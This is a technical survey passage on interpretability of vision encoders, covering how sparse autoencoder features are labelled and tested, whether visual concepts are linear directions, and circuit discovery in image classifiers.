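Changing the training objective also changes which features the dictionary learns. Thasarathan and colleagues compared their shared dictionary with SAEs trained on each model separately. Only 23% of the shared dictionary's features had a close match in the SigLIP SAE, 26% in the DINOv2 SAE and 38% in the classifier's SAE. Features that fired together across all three models were more likely to have a close match. Anyone who plans to rely on a single feature, for example to stop CLIP from responding to written text in images, should therefore train the dictionary at least twice and check that the feature reappears.

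## Checking that a visual feature means what its label says

Anyone who removes a "blond" feature or trusts a "dog" feature relies on its label. For images, the evidence for a label is usually the pictures that activate the feature most, which leave much more room for error than the passages used for text.

### Why the top pictures mislead

Photographs that share one property usually share several. If the images that activate a feature most strongly all show a bird on a flowering branch, the feature may respond to the bird, the branch, the blossom or the blurred background. A heat map narrows the choice to a region, but the feature could still be responding to that region's colour, texture or shape. *From Activation to Intervention* shows two features that activate on nearly identical images and regions, although one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is.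 It also reports that many features are hard for people to describe at all.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, measured a common mistake, labeling a feature as an animal when it responds to the background. They trained SAEs on the vision encoders of two VLMs, Gemma 3 and InternVL3, and had each VLM label the features in two ways. In one, the VLM was given the five top-activating images. In the other, it was given a blank white image while the researchers added the feature's direction to every patch inside the encoder. They then examined the 300 features on which the two labels differed most in how well they matched the region where the feature fires. When the top images had heat maps drawn over them, 125 of the 300 InternVL3 features had a top-image label that named an animal and a steering label that named a background.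 When the researchers instead hid every patch where the feature did not fire, the number fell to 19. Because they chose these features for the disagreement between labels, 125 in 300 is not the error rate of the whole dictionary.

Steering labels did worse overall. To test a label, Ferrando and colleagues generated new pictures from it and checked how often such a picture activated the feature more strongly than a random ImageNet photograph did. For Gemma 3, the figure was 68% for steering labels, 79% for labels from top images with heat maps, and 84% when the VLM had both kinds of evidence. The test can miss a wrong label, because a picture generated from "bird perched on a branch" also contains a branch, so a feature for branches would pass with that label.

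Some labels are ambiguous even when they fit. Thasarathan and colleagues found depth and perspective features only in DINOv2, but Ferrando and colleagues later found SigLIP features whose labels mention both. One label describes a blurred background that creates a sense of depth, so the feature could represent either depth or blur.

Labels can also come from a text SAE, as in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*. Whatever its source, a label needs testing on images that weren't used to write it.

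### Predicting activations from a label

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to test feature explanations for text. A language model reads passages marked with a feature's strength at each token and writes an explanation of the feature. A model then receives the explanation with new, unmarked passages and predicts the strength at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths.

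*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* adapts the test to images by turning pieces of the picture into text:

1. Train an SAE on patch vectors.
2. Cut each picture into a 4×4 grid. Have LLaVA describe the texture, shapes and colours in each of the 16 squares, and average the feature's strength over the patches in each square.
3. Take the ten pictures that activate the feature most. For five of them, give Gemma, an open model from Google, the captions and the strengths (as whole numbers from 0 to 10) and ask for the common concept.
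4. Give Gemma that concept and the captions for the other five pictures and five random ones. Ask it to predict the strength in all 160 squares.
5. Correlate the predictions p with the true strengths t.

```
r = Σ(t − t̄)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(t − t̄)² · Σ(p − p̄)² )
```

Suppose there were only four squares, with true strengths 0, 0, 8 and 10 and predictions 0, 2, 6 and 10. Both lists average 4.5. The products of the paired deviations from that average add up to 67, and the squared deviations add up to 83 for the true strengths and 59 for the predictions, so r = 67/√(83 × 59), or about 0.96. Halving the predictions to 0, 1, 3 and 5 would give the same r, because correlation ignores scale.

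A label can score well without fully explaining a feature. Gemma labelled one DINOv2 feature as green vegetation, and the label scored 0.76, even though predictions based on it were 8 or 9 in several squares where the true strength was 5. The label also doesn't explain why a square of blue and white sky had a strength of 6, higher than the 5 for a grassy field. Gemma had been given that sky square as an example when it wrote the label.

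### Good reconstruction, low scores

The paper ran the test on three types of SAE, three encoders and three datasets, with 200 features for each of the 27 combinations. R² is the share of variance explained:

| SAE type | Active features per patch | R² | Mean label score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | about 6,100 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 |
| Top-k | about 2,400 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.02–0.16 |
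| Matching pursuit | 100 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 |

A matching-pursuit SAE picks features one at a time, each the best fit to what the earlier ones left unexplained. A dictionary can reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still have features that the labels barely predict. Shuffling the captions in one set-up lowered the score for how well labels predict features from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score does depend on the captions.

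However, two of the three types are hardly sparse. Like most of Prisma's patch dictionaries, they use more active features than the vector has dimensions, so they should reconstruct it well whatever the features mean. In the ReLU SAEs, about half of all features are active on the average patch, probably because a normalization step centres each feature's input around zero and the penalty is too weak to lower that share. Matching pursuit, the only type with a sparse code, had the highest mean in six of the nine combinations of encoder and dataset. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence against SAEs with 32 active features than they first appear, although even 0.43 is a modest score.

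Text SAEs also scored low, at about 0.15, in a 2024 study that used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. This doesn't show that visual features are easier to explain, because predicting feature strengths for words is a different task from predicting them for captioned squares.

The captions lose information too. One square may contain half a wing and some sky, and Gemma receives only what LLaVA includes in the caption. Replacing the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 4 with the 4-billion one raised the mean score from 0.20 to 0.33, but the 12- and 26-billion versions reached only 0.35 and 0.33. Scores would level off like this if the captions were limiting them, but also if the features had no simple description. A low score could result from a problem with the feature, the caption, the explanation or the prediction.

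To compare the score with human judgment, the researchers gave people the same two tasks, with the strengths drawn on the pictures instead of captions. They kept the answers of 16 participants. Across 14 images, Gemma's score for an image correlated with people's at r = 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be weak or very strong. The study covered only two features, tree branches and water. Both have obvious names, so it provides little evidence about features whose labels are hardest to check.

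Other measures of interpretability didn't agree with this score or, for the most part, with each other. The monosemanticity score was unrelated to it, possibly in part because this version of the formula divides by the number of all image pairs, so a feature that fires on few images scores near zero however similar those images are. The 27 combinations also come from only three types of SAE with very different sparsity, so a correlation across them largely reflects differences between the types.

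### Testing labels on the pictures themselves

Newer models can skip the captions. *From Activation to Intervention* used 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and encoder, with five pairs of pictures per feature. The encoder represents the two pictures in a pair as very similar overall, but only one activates the feature strongly. GPT-5.6 Terra had to pick that one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

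With only a text label, accuracy was 59–63% on birds and cars and 71–74% on ImageNet. Replacing the label with the top-activating pictures and heat maps gave 61–67% and 72–75%. Adding pictures that hardly activate the feature raised accuracy on birds and cars to 68–73%. Such pictures are also easy to use when writing labels. In a smaller test with 200 features, showing them to the labelling model raised the accuracy of its text labels from 63% to 67%.

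The paper contributes a third kind of evidence by strengthening or weakening one feature in the patch vectors and using a decoder to draw the resulting picture. For one bird feature, the ordinary examples didn't show whether it represented pale tail feathers, the tail's pose or flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail bright white. Adding such pictures raised scores by another 1.1 to 1.8 points on birds and cars, but on ImageNet it helped with one encoder and hurt with the other. The drawings are also imprecise. When the researchers fed them back through the encoder, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64% of the time.

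### Pairs that differ in one attribute

All these tests measure whether a model can guess what a feature does. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses human annotations instead. Its images are CUB bird photographs, annotated with attributes such as breast pattern, and COCO scenes, annotated with objects. For each attribute, it looks for the feature that best picks out the images with that attribute, as measured by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose 60 photographs show a striped breast, and a feature fires on 40 photographs, 30 of which show one. Precision is 30/40, recall is 30/60, and F1 is 0.6.

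A dictionary may split one attribute among several features, so the method can combine up to three. It sets aside the photographs that the first feature covers, finds another feature that fits the rest, and counts the attribute as present if any chosen feature fires. A second feature that fires on 20 other photographs, 15 of them striped, would raise F1 to 0.75. This works when the features cover different cases of an attribute, but less well for the paper's example of a striped belly split into "stripes" and "belly", where both features would have to fire together.

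A match can also be a coincidence. If most striped birds in the dataset stand among reeds, a feature that responds to reeds will also match the label "striped". To rule this out, the researchers built pairs of images that differ in one attribute, the visual counterpart of swapping "Eiffel Tower" for "Colosseum" in a sentence. For synCUB, the image generator FLUX.2 changed one attribute of a bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, while keeping its pose and background. For synCOCO, it removed one kind of object from a scene. A classifier and then people checked the results.

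The perturbation score asks whether the matched features respond as they should:

```
score = Δ(features for the added attribute) − Δ(features for the removed attribute)
```

Each Δ is the share of pairs in which the matched features switch on, minus the share in which they switch off. If the "spotted" features switch on in 40% of the pairs and the "solid" features switch off in 30%, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. The score can't exceed 1 for synCOCO because it has only removals. The researchers also checked that features matched to untouched attributes stayed stable, so the edits don't seem to affect all features.

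They then tested which measures distinguish a trained SAE from one with random weights. For the untrained SAE, the F1 match dropped clearly and the perturbation score fell almost to zero, but the monosemanticity score hardly changed. Another published score, based on training a predictor to link features with attributes, separated the two SAEs on COCO but not on bird images. The untrained SAE even scored higher on a measure of whether similar images stay similar in the SAE's code, which makes sense because random projections tend to preserve distances.

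The pairs also show a drawback of large dictionaries. On the CUB bird photographs, the F1 match for top-k SAEs, minus that of an untrained SAE of the same size, improved up to 2,048 features, while the perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the perturbation score also declined in the larger dictionaries for three of the four SAE types. A larger dictionary has more candidate features, and some will match an attribute because they detect something that usually accompanies it. It may also split "striped breast" into features for particular species, which would match the original photographs well but not activate when FLUX.2 adds stripes to a different bird. On CUB, the SAEs may also have memorized photographs, since they trained on so few. The paper recommends dictionaries of moderate size, though the best size depended on the dataset and the type of SAE.

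A supervised linear probe on the same embeddings matched the annotations far better than any dictionary did. The encoder therefore holds attribute information that one to three features don't capture, and someone who already knows which attribute to look for would do better with a probe.

### Comparisons with random dictionaries

An SAE with entirely random weights is an easy baseline to beat. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses harder ones, mainly on language models. In one, training can change each feature's direction, but the direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Using labels for these features, a language model could distinguish passages that activate a feature from those that don't with 87% accuracy, compared with 90% for ordinary SAEs.

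Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. However, their random baseline leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component 0.6 long at right angles to it (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). A stricter baseline froze the encoder, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. Only about 30% of its features had labels that scored above 70%.

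For images, Korznikov and colleagues provide only a qualitative comparison. They compared Prisma's SAEs for four layers of CLIP with counterparts that had random weights. For selected features that rarely fire, they displayed ImageNet pictures at several levels of activation. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed a clearer single concept, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and they write that the distinction from random features is "not always sharp". Without ratings or a count of the clear features, the pictures can't show how large the advantage of training is. The pictures also don't contradict the synCUB result, which concerns CLIP's final embedding and a fixed list of attributes. Testing the partly frozen SAEs on synCUB would measure the advantage of training.

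### Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

Attention can make a feature fire on one patch because of evidence in others, so a heat map of where the feature fires may not show what it responds to. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a CLIP feature, labelled "Despair", that fires most strongly on a patch of floor in the background but depends on spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture.

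Their method starts from how strongly the feature fires at a patch and works backwards through the SAE's encoder and CLIP's layers to estimate how much each input patch contributed. Several attribution methods can do this. AttnLRP, which passes relevance back layer by layer with special rules for attention, performed best in their tests.

Attribution scores are estimates, so Han and colleagues checked them with an insertion test. They started with a blank image, added the original patches in order of attributed importance, and recorded how quickly the feature's activation returned. They then repeated the test with the patches ordered by how strongly the feature fired on them. Activation returned faster with the attribution order across the layers they tested, and slightly faster even for features that fire on the same patches that provide their evidence. One weakness of the test is that a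 few patches on a blank canvas look like nothing CLIP saw in training. Removing the same patches from the full picture would be a useful second check.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Before layer 9, they found few features whose firing location did not match the attribution, and all of those fired only on the class token. The share of mismatched features peaked at about 14% in layer 22. The judgments are subjective, and the 14% figure is a rough estimate based on 100 features. Some of these features may reflect the unusually long patch vectors that store global information.

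Hiding every patch where a feature doesn't fire stopped most of the mistakes in which labellers named a background feature after an animal. But for "Despair", it would hide the pills and the face and leave the labeller with a piece of floor. At least in late layers, labellers should therefore use attribution to find the patches that made the feature fire before they hide any.

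## Whether visual concepts are sparse linear directions

A label can fail because the labeller looked at the wrong pictures or because the model doesn't store the concept as a single direction. Better labelling won't help in the second case. Several groups have examined how well the linear representation hypothesis, which SAEs rely on, fits vision encoders.

### Three conditions

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, state the hypothesis formally. An activation with d numbers satisfies it if it equals a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary D of c unit-length directions, and if

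```
more directions than dimensions:  c ≫ d
near-orthogonality:               |Dᵢ·Dⱼ| ≤ ε  for all i ≠ j
few active at once:               at most k nonzero weights, with k ≪ c
```

Meeting these conditions would not prove that the directions are concepts. Engineers choose c before training, and with a top-k SAE they choose k too, which leaves how well the dictionary reconstructs the activations to be tested. Even random directions are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically around 0.04 or less, so a random dictionary would meet the near-orthogonality condition. The conditions also don't require that anyone can name a direction or that later layers use it. More than one dictionary can meet them, because separate training runs give different dictionaries, and these can't all be the list of the model's concepts.

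### What DINOv2's features do

Fel, Wang and colleagues trained an archetypal SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2, using 1.4 million ImageNet images. It explained more than 88% of the variance with an average of eight active features per token, whereas most patch dictionaries in *Prisma* used hundreds. A code for image patches can therefore be quite sparse, at least for this encoder.

They then measured which features matter for which task. If a linear probe W makes a prediction from an activation, the prediction is approximately a sum over features, so each feature's importance is its average strength times the weight the probe gives its direction:

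```
W·a ≈ Σ zᵢ·(W·Dᵢ)        importance of i = average(zᵢ)·(W·Dᵢ)
```

Classifying images uses more of the dictionary than outlining objects or estimating depth, probably because the classifier has many more outputs. For several animal categories, one of the most important features fires everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features. They depend on the animal, since they stop firing when it is removed from the picture, but a heat map would suggest that the model relies on the background. Some of the features that Ferrando and colleagues counted as background features with animal labels may be Elsewhere features, which would make the animal labels partly right.

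The top 50 features for outlining objects all fire along edges and contours. For depth, removing particular cues from pictures revealed three main groups of features, which respond to perspective lines, shadows and sudden changes in fine texture. Some features respond to a mixture of these. Hundreds of others fire only on the registers and track properties of the whole scene, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style. Leaving registers out of the training set is sensible for a patch dictionary, but it means missing these features.

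### Signs of another structure

Other results fit the hypothesis less well. Three features fire across the whole dataset and encode whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom, so part of the code is dense. The directions overlap more than random ones would, especially among features used for the same task. Some pairs of features, such as those for white shirts and black shirts, point in almost exactly opposite directions.

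The SAE itself probably accounts for some of this. Its feature strengths can't be negative, so an axis from black to white needs two opposite features even if the model uses one direction. An archetypal SAE also builds its features from averages of real activations. Those activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the features would overlap more than random vectors anyway. Fel and colleagues similarly point out that reconstruction error pushes an SAE to place more features where activations vary most.

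Their analysis of single images doesn't need a dictionary. The patch vectors of one picture lie near a low-dimensional, connected surface, and neighbouring patches have similar vectors. This pattern remains after the researchers remove the directions that encode position, so position explains only part of it. But neighbouring patches often look alike, for example when they show the same fur, and the strengths of sparse features would then also change gradually from patch to patch. The similarity between neighbouring vectors therefore doesn't rule out linear directions.

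### Concepts as regions

Fel and colleagues propose an alternative, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, in which a concept is a bounded region around a few prototypes, or archetypes. Archetypes come in groups, for example animals, colours and textures. An activation is a weighted average within each active group, added up over the groups:

```
x = Σ_groups ( Σⱼ wⱼ·aⱼ )     (in each group, wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1)
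```

A patch might be mostly rabbit among the animals, brown among the colours and fluffy among the textures. The possible weighted averages of a group's archetypes fill a shape with those archetypes at its corners. The Minkowski sum of several shapes is the set of all points obtained by adding one point from each.

Suppose one group contains cat at (0, 0) and dog at (4, 0), and another contains dark at (0, 0) and bright at (0, 2). Their sums fill a rectangle 4 wide and 2 high. A patch at (1, 1) is 75% cat, 25% dog and half bright. Steering it towards "dog" means adding α·(1, 0):

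| α | Patch | Linear "dog" score | Distance from the dog edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | (4, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | (7, 1) | 7 | 3 |

At α = 3 the patch is fully dog. At α = 6 it is outside the rectangle, as far from the dog edge as it was at the start, and would have to be a mixture of 175% dog and −75% cat. A linear probe would not reveal this problem because its score keeps rising. Moving the patch only a fraction of the way to (4, 1) can't overshoot.

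Fel and colleagues suggest that this is why strong steering stops working, but they illustrate it with a schematic, not measurements. Strong steering could also fail if concepts are linear directions, because the model may behave unpredictably when a feature is pushed beyond the strength that any training picture produces.

The theoretical argument comes from attention. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to one, and the layer adds the heads' outputs together, which matches the formula. However, the averaged vectors change with every image, so this doesn't show that fixed archetypes exist. The argument also leaves out the MLPs, and it applies to text transformers too.

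The empirical evidence is preliminary, as Fel and colleagues say. They reconstructed an image's tokens from about ten archetypes as accurately as with the SAE, but those archetypes describe only that image, while the SAE uses one dictionary for all images. They also found that straight lines between two tokens soon leave the region where real tokens lie, while paths through neighbouring tokens stay close to it. Such paths would stay close in any dataset, because they consist of real tokens. The straight-line result is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex shapes is itself convex and so contains the straight line between any two of its points. The discrepancy could arise because the two tokens have different active groups, but that would need a separate test.

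Even if the hypothesis is right, activations from one layer can't reveal the groups, because different sets of shapes can have the same sum. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to narrow down the possibilities. Attributes may still be readable with a linear projection. In the rectangle, for example, the dog weight is the horizontal coordinate divided by 4. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) adopts the Minkowski view and still assumes that one linear projection can read each type of attribute.

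### The guess inside each SAE

The choice of SAE affects which of these structures a researcher can find. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, examined the set of activations on which a feature fires. In a ReLU SAE, it fires wherever w·x + b > 0, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU, a variant with a learned threshold, has the same kind of boundary. The researchers also designed an SAE called SpaDE, which compares an activation with learned prototypes:

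```
z = Sparsemax(−λ·‖x − wᵢ‖²)
```

Sparsemax turns the scores into non-negative strengths, most of them zero, that add up to one. A SpaDE code is therefore a weighted average, like one group in the Minkowski hypothesis.

| Design | A feature fires when | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | the activation is on one side of a flat boundary | those that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
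| Top-k | its score is among the k highest | those that differ in angle and have equal numbers of dimensions |
| SpaDE | its prototype is closer than most others | those that form separate clusters |
| Matching pursuit | it best fits what earlier features left over | those that form a hierarchy |

To test the guess about dimensions, Hindupur and colleagues made artificial clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. Top-k SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so no single k suited every cluster. BatchTopK should reduce this problem. On DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet categories, SpaDE's features matched single categories best, and a few matched perfectly. But ten mutually exclusive categories are an easy case for a method that looks for clusters. The dictionaries also had only 200 features for 768 dimensions, so the test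 didn't involve more directions than dimensions.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, introduced the matching-pursuit SAE to relax near-orthogonality. Its encoder works in steps:

1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder r.
2. Find the feature j with the largest Dⱼ·r.
3. Record that value as its strength and subtract strength times direction from r.
4. Repeat until the chosen number of steps is reached.

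After each subtraction, the remainder is at right angles to the direction just used. After accounting for "animal", the encoder can detect "dog" in what is left. Directions in the dictionary may overlap as long as those used together mostly don't, and Costa and colleagues found this pattern in practice. On four vision encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, their SAE reconstructed activations better than standard SAEs did with the same number of active features.

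The matching-pursuit SAE's better reconstruction is not evidence against linear directions, because it still describes an activation as a sparse sum of directions. A standard SAE computes all its feature strengths in one step, which only roughly approximates the best sparse sum, so a step-by-step search should reconstruct activations better even if the hypothesis holds exactly. The results on CLIP's vectors for pictures and their captions are more informative. Standard SAEs mostly learned separate features for pictures and captions, while matching pursuit found many features that fire for both.

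### Text has curves too

Some concepts have a natural shape that isn't a line. Hue is circular, and researchers have found a circular code for motion direction in video models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found curves and surfaces, called concept manifolds, for days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Moving activations between the averages for "Wednesday" and "Thursday" changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, so the shape affects behaviour.

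An SAE could represent a circle with two or three features that are always active together, or with many features that each cover a short arc. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama and found a mixture of the two that they call dilution, where many partly redundant features share each manifold. For calendar years, some features fire for a particular last digit, and others carry information about the decade.

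Dilution would explain several problems with image SAEs. Two training runs can cut the same curve into different arcs, which would make the dictionaries look unstable. Strengthening one arc's feature pushes the activation off the curve, and a label for a single arc may make little sense without the neighbouring arcs. Bhalla and colleagues found that features from one manifold often don't point in similar directions and are easier to group by when they fire than by direction. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between how often two features fire together and how similar their directions are. This is consistent with dilution, but a weak correlation could also arise without manifolds.

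Finding that concepts lie on a curve doesn't by itself refute the linear hypothesis. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), ordered circles, such as the one formed by the months, can arise when a network compresses linear features that are correlated in the data. The paper allows for exceptions in which a direction stores a coordinate instead of the strength of a concept. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) adds that the days of the week can form a curve while a linear boundary still separates Monday from the other days.

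### Linear within one kind of picture

The most direct evidence on directions in vision comes from Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?* They tested 46 vision encoders on ten changes, such as two to three, clean to dirty and young to old. For the change from two to three, they used handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered objects and dots. Within each kind of picture, they matched similar images of two and three, subtracted their vectors, and checked whether the differences pointed the same way.

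Within one kind of picture, the shared direction was detectable in 99.1% of tests. Between kinds, such as from digits to fingers, it was detectable in 52.2%. The results varied a lot by concept, from 99.3% for "dog to horse" down to 18.3% for "dry to wet". They also varied by encoder. For "two to three", the shared direction was detectable in all 12 pairings with CLIP but in only 4 of 12 with a supervised classifier.

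Detectable agreement can still be weak. CLIP's average cosines were 0.51–0.74 within a kind of picture but only 0.08–0.29 between kinds. Some of the mismatch comes from the method, since two handwritten digits differ in more than their value. But Sonthalia and colleagues also used a direction from one kind of picture to classify another, and this worked better for encoders with higher agreement between kinds. Anyone who trains a probe or steering vector on one kind of picture should therefore test it on others before relying on it.

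Training also affects how much a linear probe can read. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, compared DINOv2 with MAE, which learns by filling in missing pixels, and iBOT, which combines elements of both approaches. They predicted depth with a linear probe, with an MLP that processes each patch separately, and with a DPT decoder, which combines information from the whole picture. The scores are the share of depth estimates within a factor of 1.25 of the truth:

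| Encoder | Linear | MLP | DPT decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.916 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| iBOT | 0.820 | 0.838 | 0.852 |
| MAE | 0.603 | 0.639 | 0.702 |

MAE gains most from the larger decoder, so more of its depth information is spread over several patches or needs nonlinear processing. To see how many directions the linear probe used, Zhou and colleagues decomposed its weight matrix, kept only the k most important directions of the activations, and reran the probe without retraining it. MAE reached 98% of its linear score with 32 directions, while DINOv2 needed at least 64. The part of MAE's depth information that a linear probe can read is thus smaller and coarser, even though that information as a whole is more dispersed.

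Removing those directions reduced accuracy to below 0.18. This shows that the probe relied on them, but the remaining directions may still contain information about depth. Training a new probe on the remaining directions could test this. Depth takes up dozens of directions in both models, so it is unlikely to be a single feature. This is consistent with the several kinds of depth cue in DINOv2.

### Kind or degree

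Linear methods work on images to some extent. Supervised probes can predict bird attributes from image embeddings, and removing SAE features protected CLIP against some typographic attacks. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that encoders need linear structure to handle new combinations of familiar concepts.

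The evidence so far suggests that vision and text models differ in degree. Text models also have circles and other curved structures, which SAEs fragment, and the attention argument for Minkowski sums applies to both kinds of model. Vision may still be harder, because properties such as position, depth and lighting vary continuously and apply to almost every patch. The number three also looks completely different as a digit and as raised fingers, whereas a text often contains the word "three".

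Most studies examine only one of the two, so a firmer answer needs the same measurement on both. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) offers one candidate. When a linear feature gets stronger, the activation moves along the feature's direction, whereas a point moving on a circle around the origin moves at right angles to its position vector. Projecting an activation onto the directions in which it can vary locally therefore keeps the linear part and removes much of the curved part.

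In a small network that did modular addition and reconstructed a sparse vector, keeping only the linear part preserved the reconstruction and reduced addition to chance. Keeping only the curved part did the opposite. On three language models, Mackey and colleagues found that the linear part held most of the readable content, though arithmetic was the clearest exception in two of them. Their readout needs a vocabulary, which DINOv2 lacks, but linear probes could replace the readout. If, across many concepts, the linear part held much less of the readable content in vision encoders than in language models, that would suggest a difference in kind between the two.

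A second test could use steering. A researcher would move image activations from one concept to another, first in a straight line and then along a curve through the averages of real activations, and compare how smoothly the output changes. Repeating the comparison on a text model would show whether leaving the curve disrupts the output more in vision models than in text models.

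## Finding circuits in image encoders

Probes and dictionaries can show that an encoder stores "three" or "striped", but not which components computed it or whether the final answer depends on it. Circuit analysis addresses those questions, but it needs a good corrupted input, which is easier to make for text than for pictures. A common text prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model continues with "Mary". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that changing the names removes the information the task depends on.

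An object in a photograph is harder to swap than a word in a sentence. A zebra may cover 60 of the picture's 196 patches, and if a researcher painted them grey, activation patching couldn't separate the effect of removing the zebra from the model's reaction to the grey shape.

### Removing the object

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses inpainting instead. A segmentation model outlines the object, and a second model fills the outline with plausible background. The pictures come from *ForAug* (2025), which processed ImageNet this way to provide training data for classifiers. The ForAug pipeline gives priority to cut-outs that strongly indicate the picture's category and backgrounds that don't, avoids very large cut-outs, and discards the worst 10% of backgrounds.

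Inpainting may fill the region with something new, such as a bush, and some components will react to it. A useful control would be to inpaint a region of the same size beside the zebra and check that the zebra circuit hardly responds.

### From 2,041 edges to a circuit

Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery) adapts ACDC, an algorithm for language models from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Vi-CD treats the encoder as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer, each with its own attention pattern), the MLPs and the output. An edge runs from one node to any later node that reads the first node's output from the residual stream.

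In an encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads, the attention block in layer n can read from the input and from the 13 components of each earlier layer, which makes 1 + 13(n − 1) edges. Vi-CD gives each block one shared input. If every head had its own, there would be 12 times as many edges into attention:

| Edges ending at | One shared input per layer | One input per head |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 870 | 10,440 |
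| MLPs | 1,014 | 1,014 |
| Output | 157 | 157 |
| Total | 2,041 | 11,611 |

The paper estimates that Vi-CD reduces the number of edges by a factor of roughly the number of heads, but here the factor is 5.7 because the number of edges into MLPs and the output stays the same. This reduction also means that Vi-CD can't tell which head in a layer uses an incoming signal.

To test a candidate circuit, Vi-CD feeds each node v a mixture of two runs, one on the original picture x and one on the inpainted picture x̃:

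```
in(v) = Σᵤ [ i·rᵤ(x) + (1 − i)·rᵤ(x̃) ]
```

Here rᵤ is what node u adds to the stream, and i is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. Suppose a node takes input from three others, which contribute 5, 2 and 1 with the zebra present and 1, 2 and 0 without it. In the full model, the node's total input is 8. If only the first edge is in the circuit, the total is 5 + 2 + 0 = 7. Cutting the second edge doesn't change the input, because that edge contributes 2 in both runs.

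The search starts with every edge in place:

1. Work backwards from the output, as Barez and colleagues describe for ACDC.
2. Replace the contribution along one edge with its value from the inpainted picture.
3. Measure how much the score for "zebra" changes.
4. If the change is below a threshold, cut the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.
5. Test the next edge with all earlier cuts still in place.

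Text studies often compare the model's whole output distribution before and after cutting part of the model. Żukowska and colleagues use the score of the target class instead, because most image classifiers have no fixed vocabulary of tokens. They measure a circuit's faithfulness by accuracy. For the zebra class, this is the share of zebra pictures that the model still classifies correctly when only the circuit carries information about the zebra. Each search uses 128 pictures that the full model classifies correctly, and they choose thresholds for each class that keep more than 80% of performance.

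Vi-CD kept almost all of an ImageNet classifier's accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200. It also found compact circuits in CLIP. Its circuits were about ten times sparser than equally accurate ones from EAP-IG, the strongest competing method. EAP-IG estimates each edge's effect from gradients averaged over several points between the corrupted and original activations. The paper's main text refers to circuits for each ImageNet class, but the appendix lists thresholds for only 20 classes, nine of them dog breeds.

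Plain edge attribution patching, which uses a single gradient estimate, did little better than cutting edges at random. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reported the opposite result for text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that gradient scores can work even when they match true patching effects poorly (R² of about 0.27 on one text task), because ranking the edges correctly matters more than estimating the size of their effects. In image encoders, the ranking itself seems to be wrong. The gradient estimates that make circuit discovery practical on large language models therefore may not work on images, and Vi-CD has to patch every edge at least once.

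### Why recognising a zebra is a loose task

In the Mary-and-John task, the right answer changes from prompt to prompt, and researchers can write down an algorithm for it: find the names, identify the one that occurs twice, and output the other. A circuit that always favoured "Mary" would fail on every prompt where the answer is "John".

"Zebra" is the right answer for all 128 pictures, so a circuit that made the model output "zebra" for any picture would score 100%. Żukowska and colleagues provide some evidence that their circuits are more specific than that. The circuits for two corgi breeds share more edges with each other than with the circuit for revolvers, and joining two class circuits produced a circuit that could distinguish the two classes. Running the zebra circuit on pictures of horses would test specificity more directly.

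A model might also be able to recognise a zebra from its stripes, mane or outline alone, and different pictures show different features. A faithful circuit could therefore combine several independent methods, while a circuit for a text task usually implements one algorithm.

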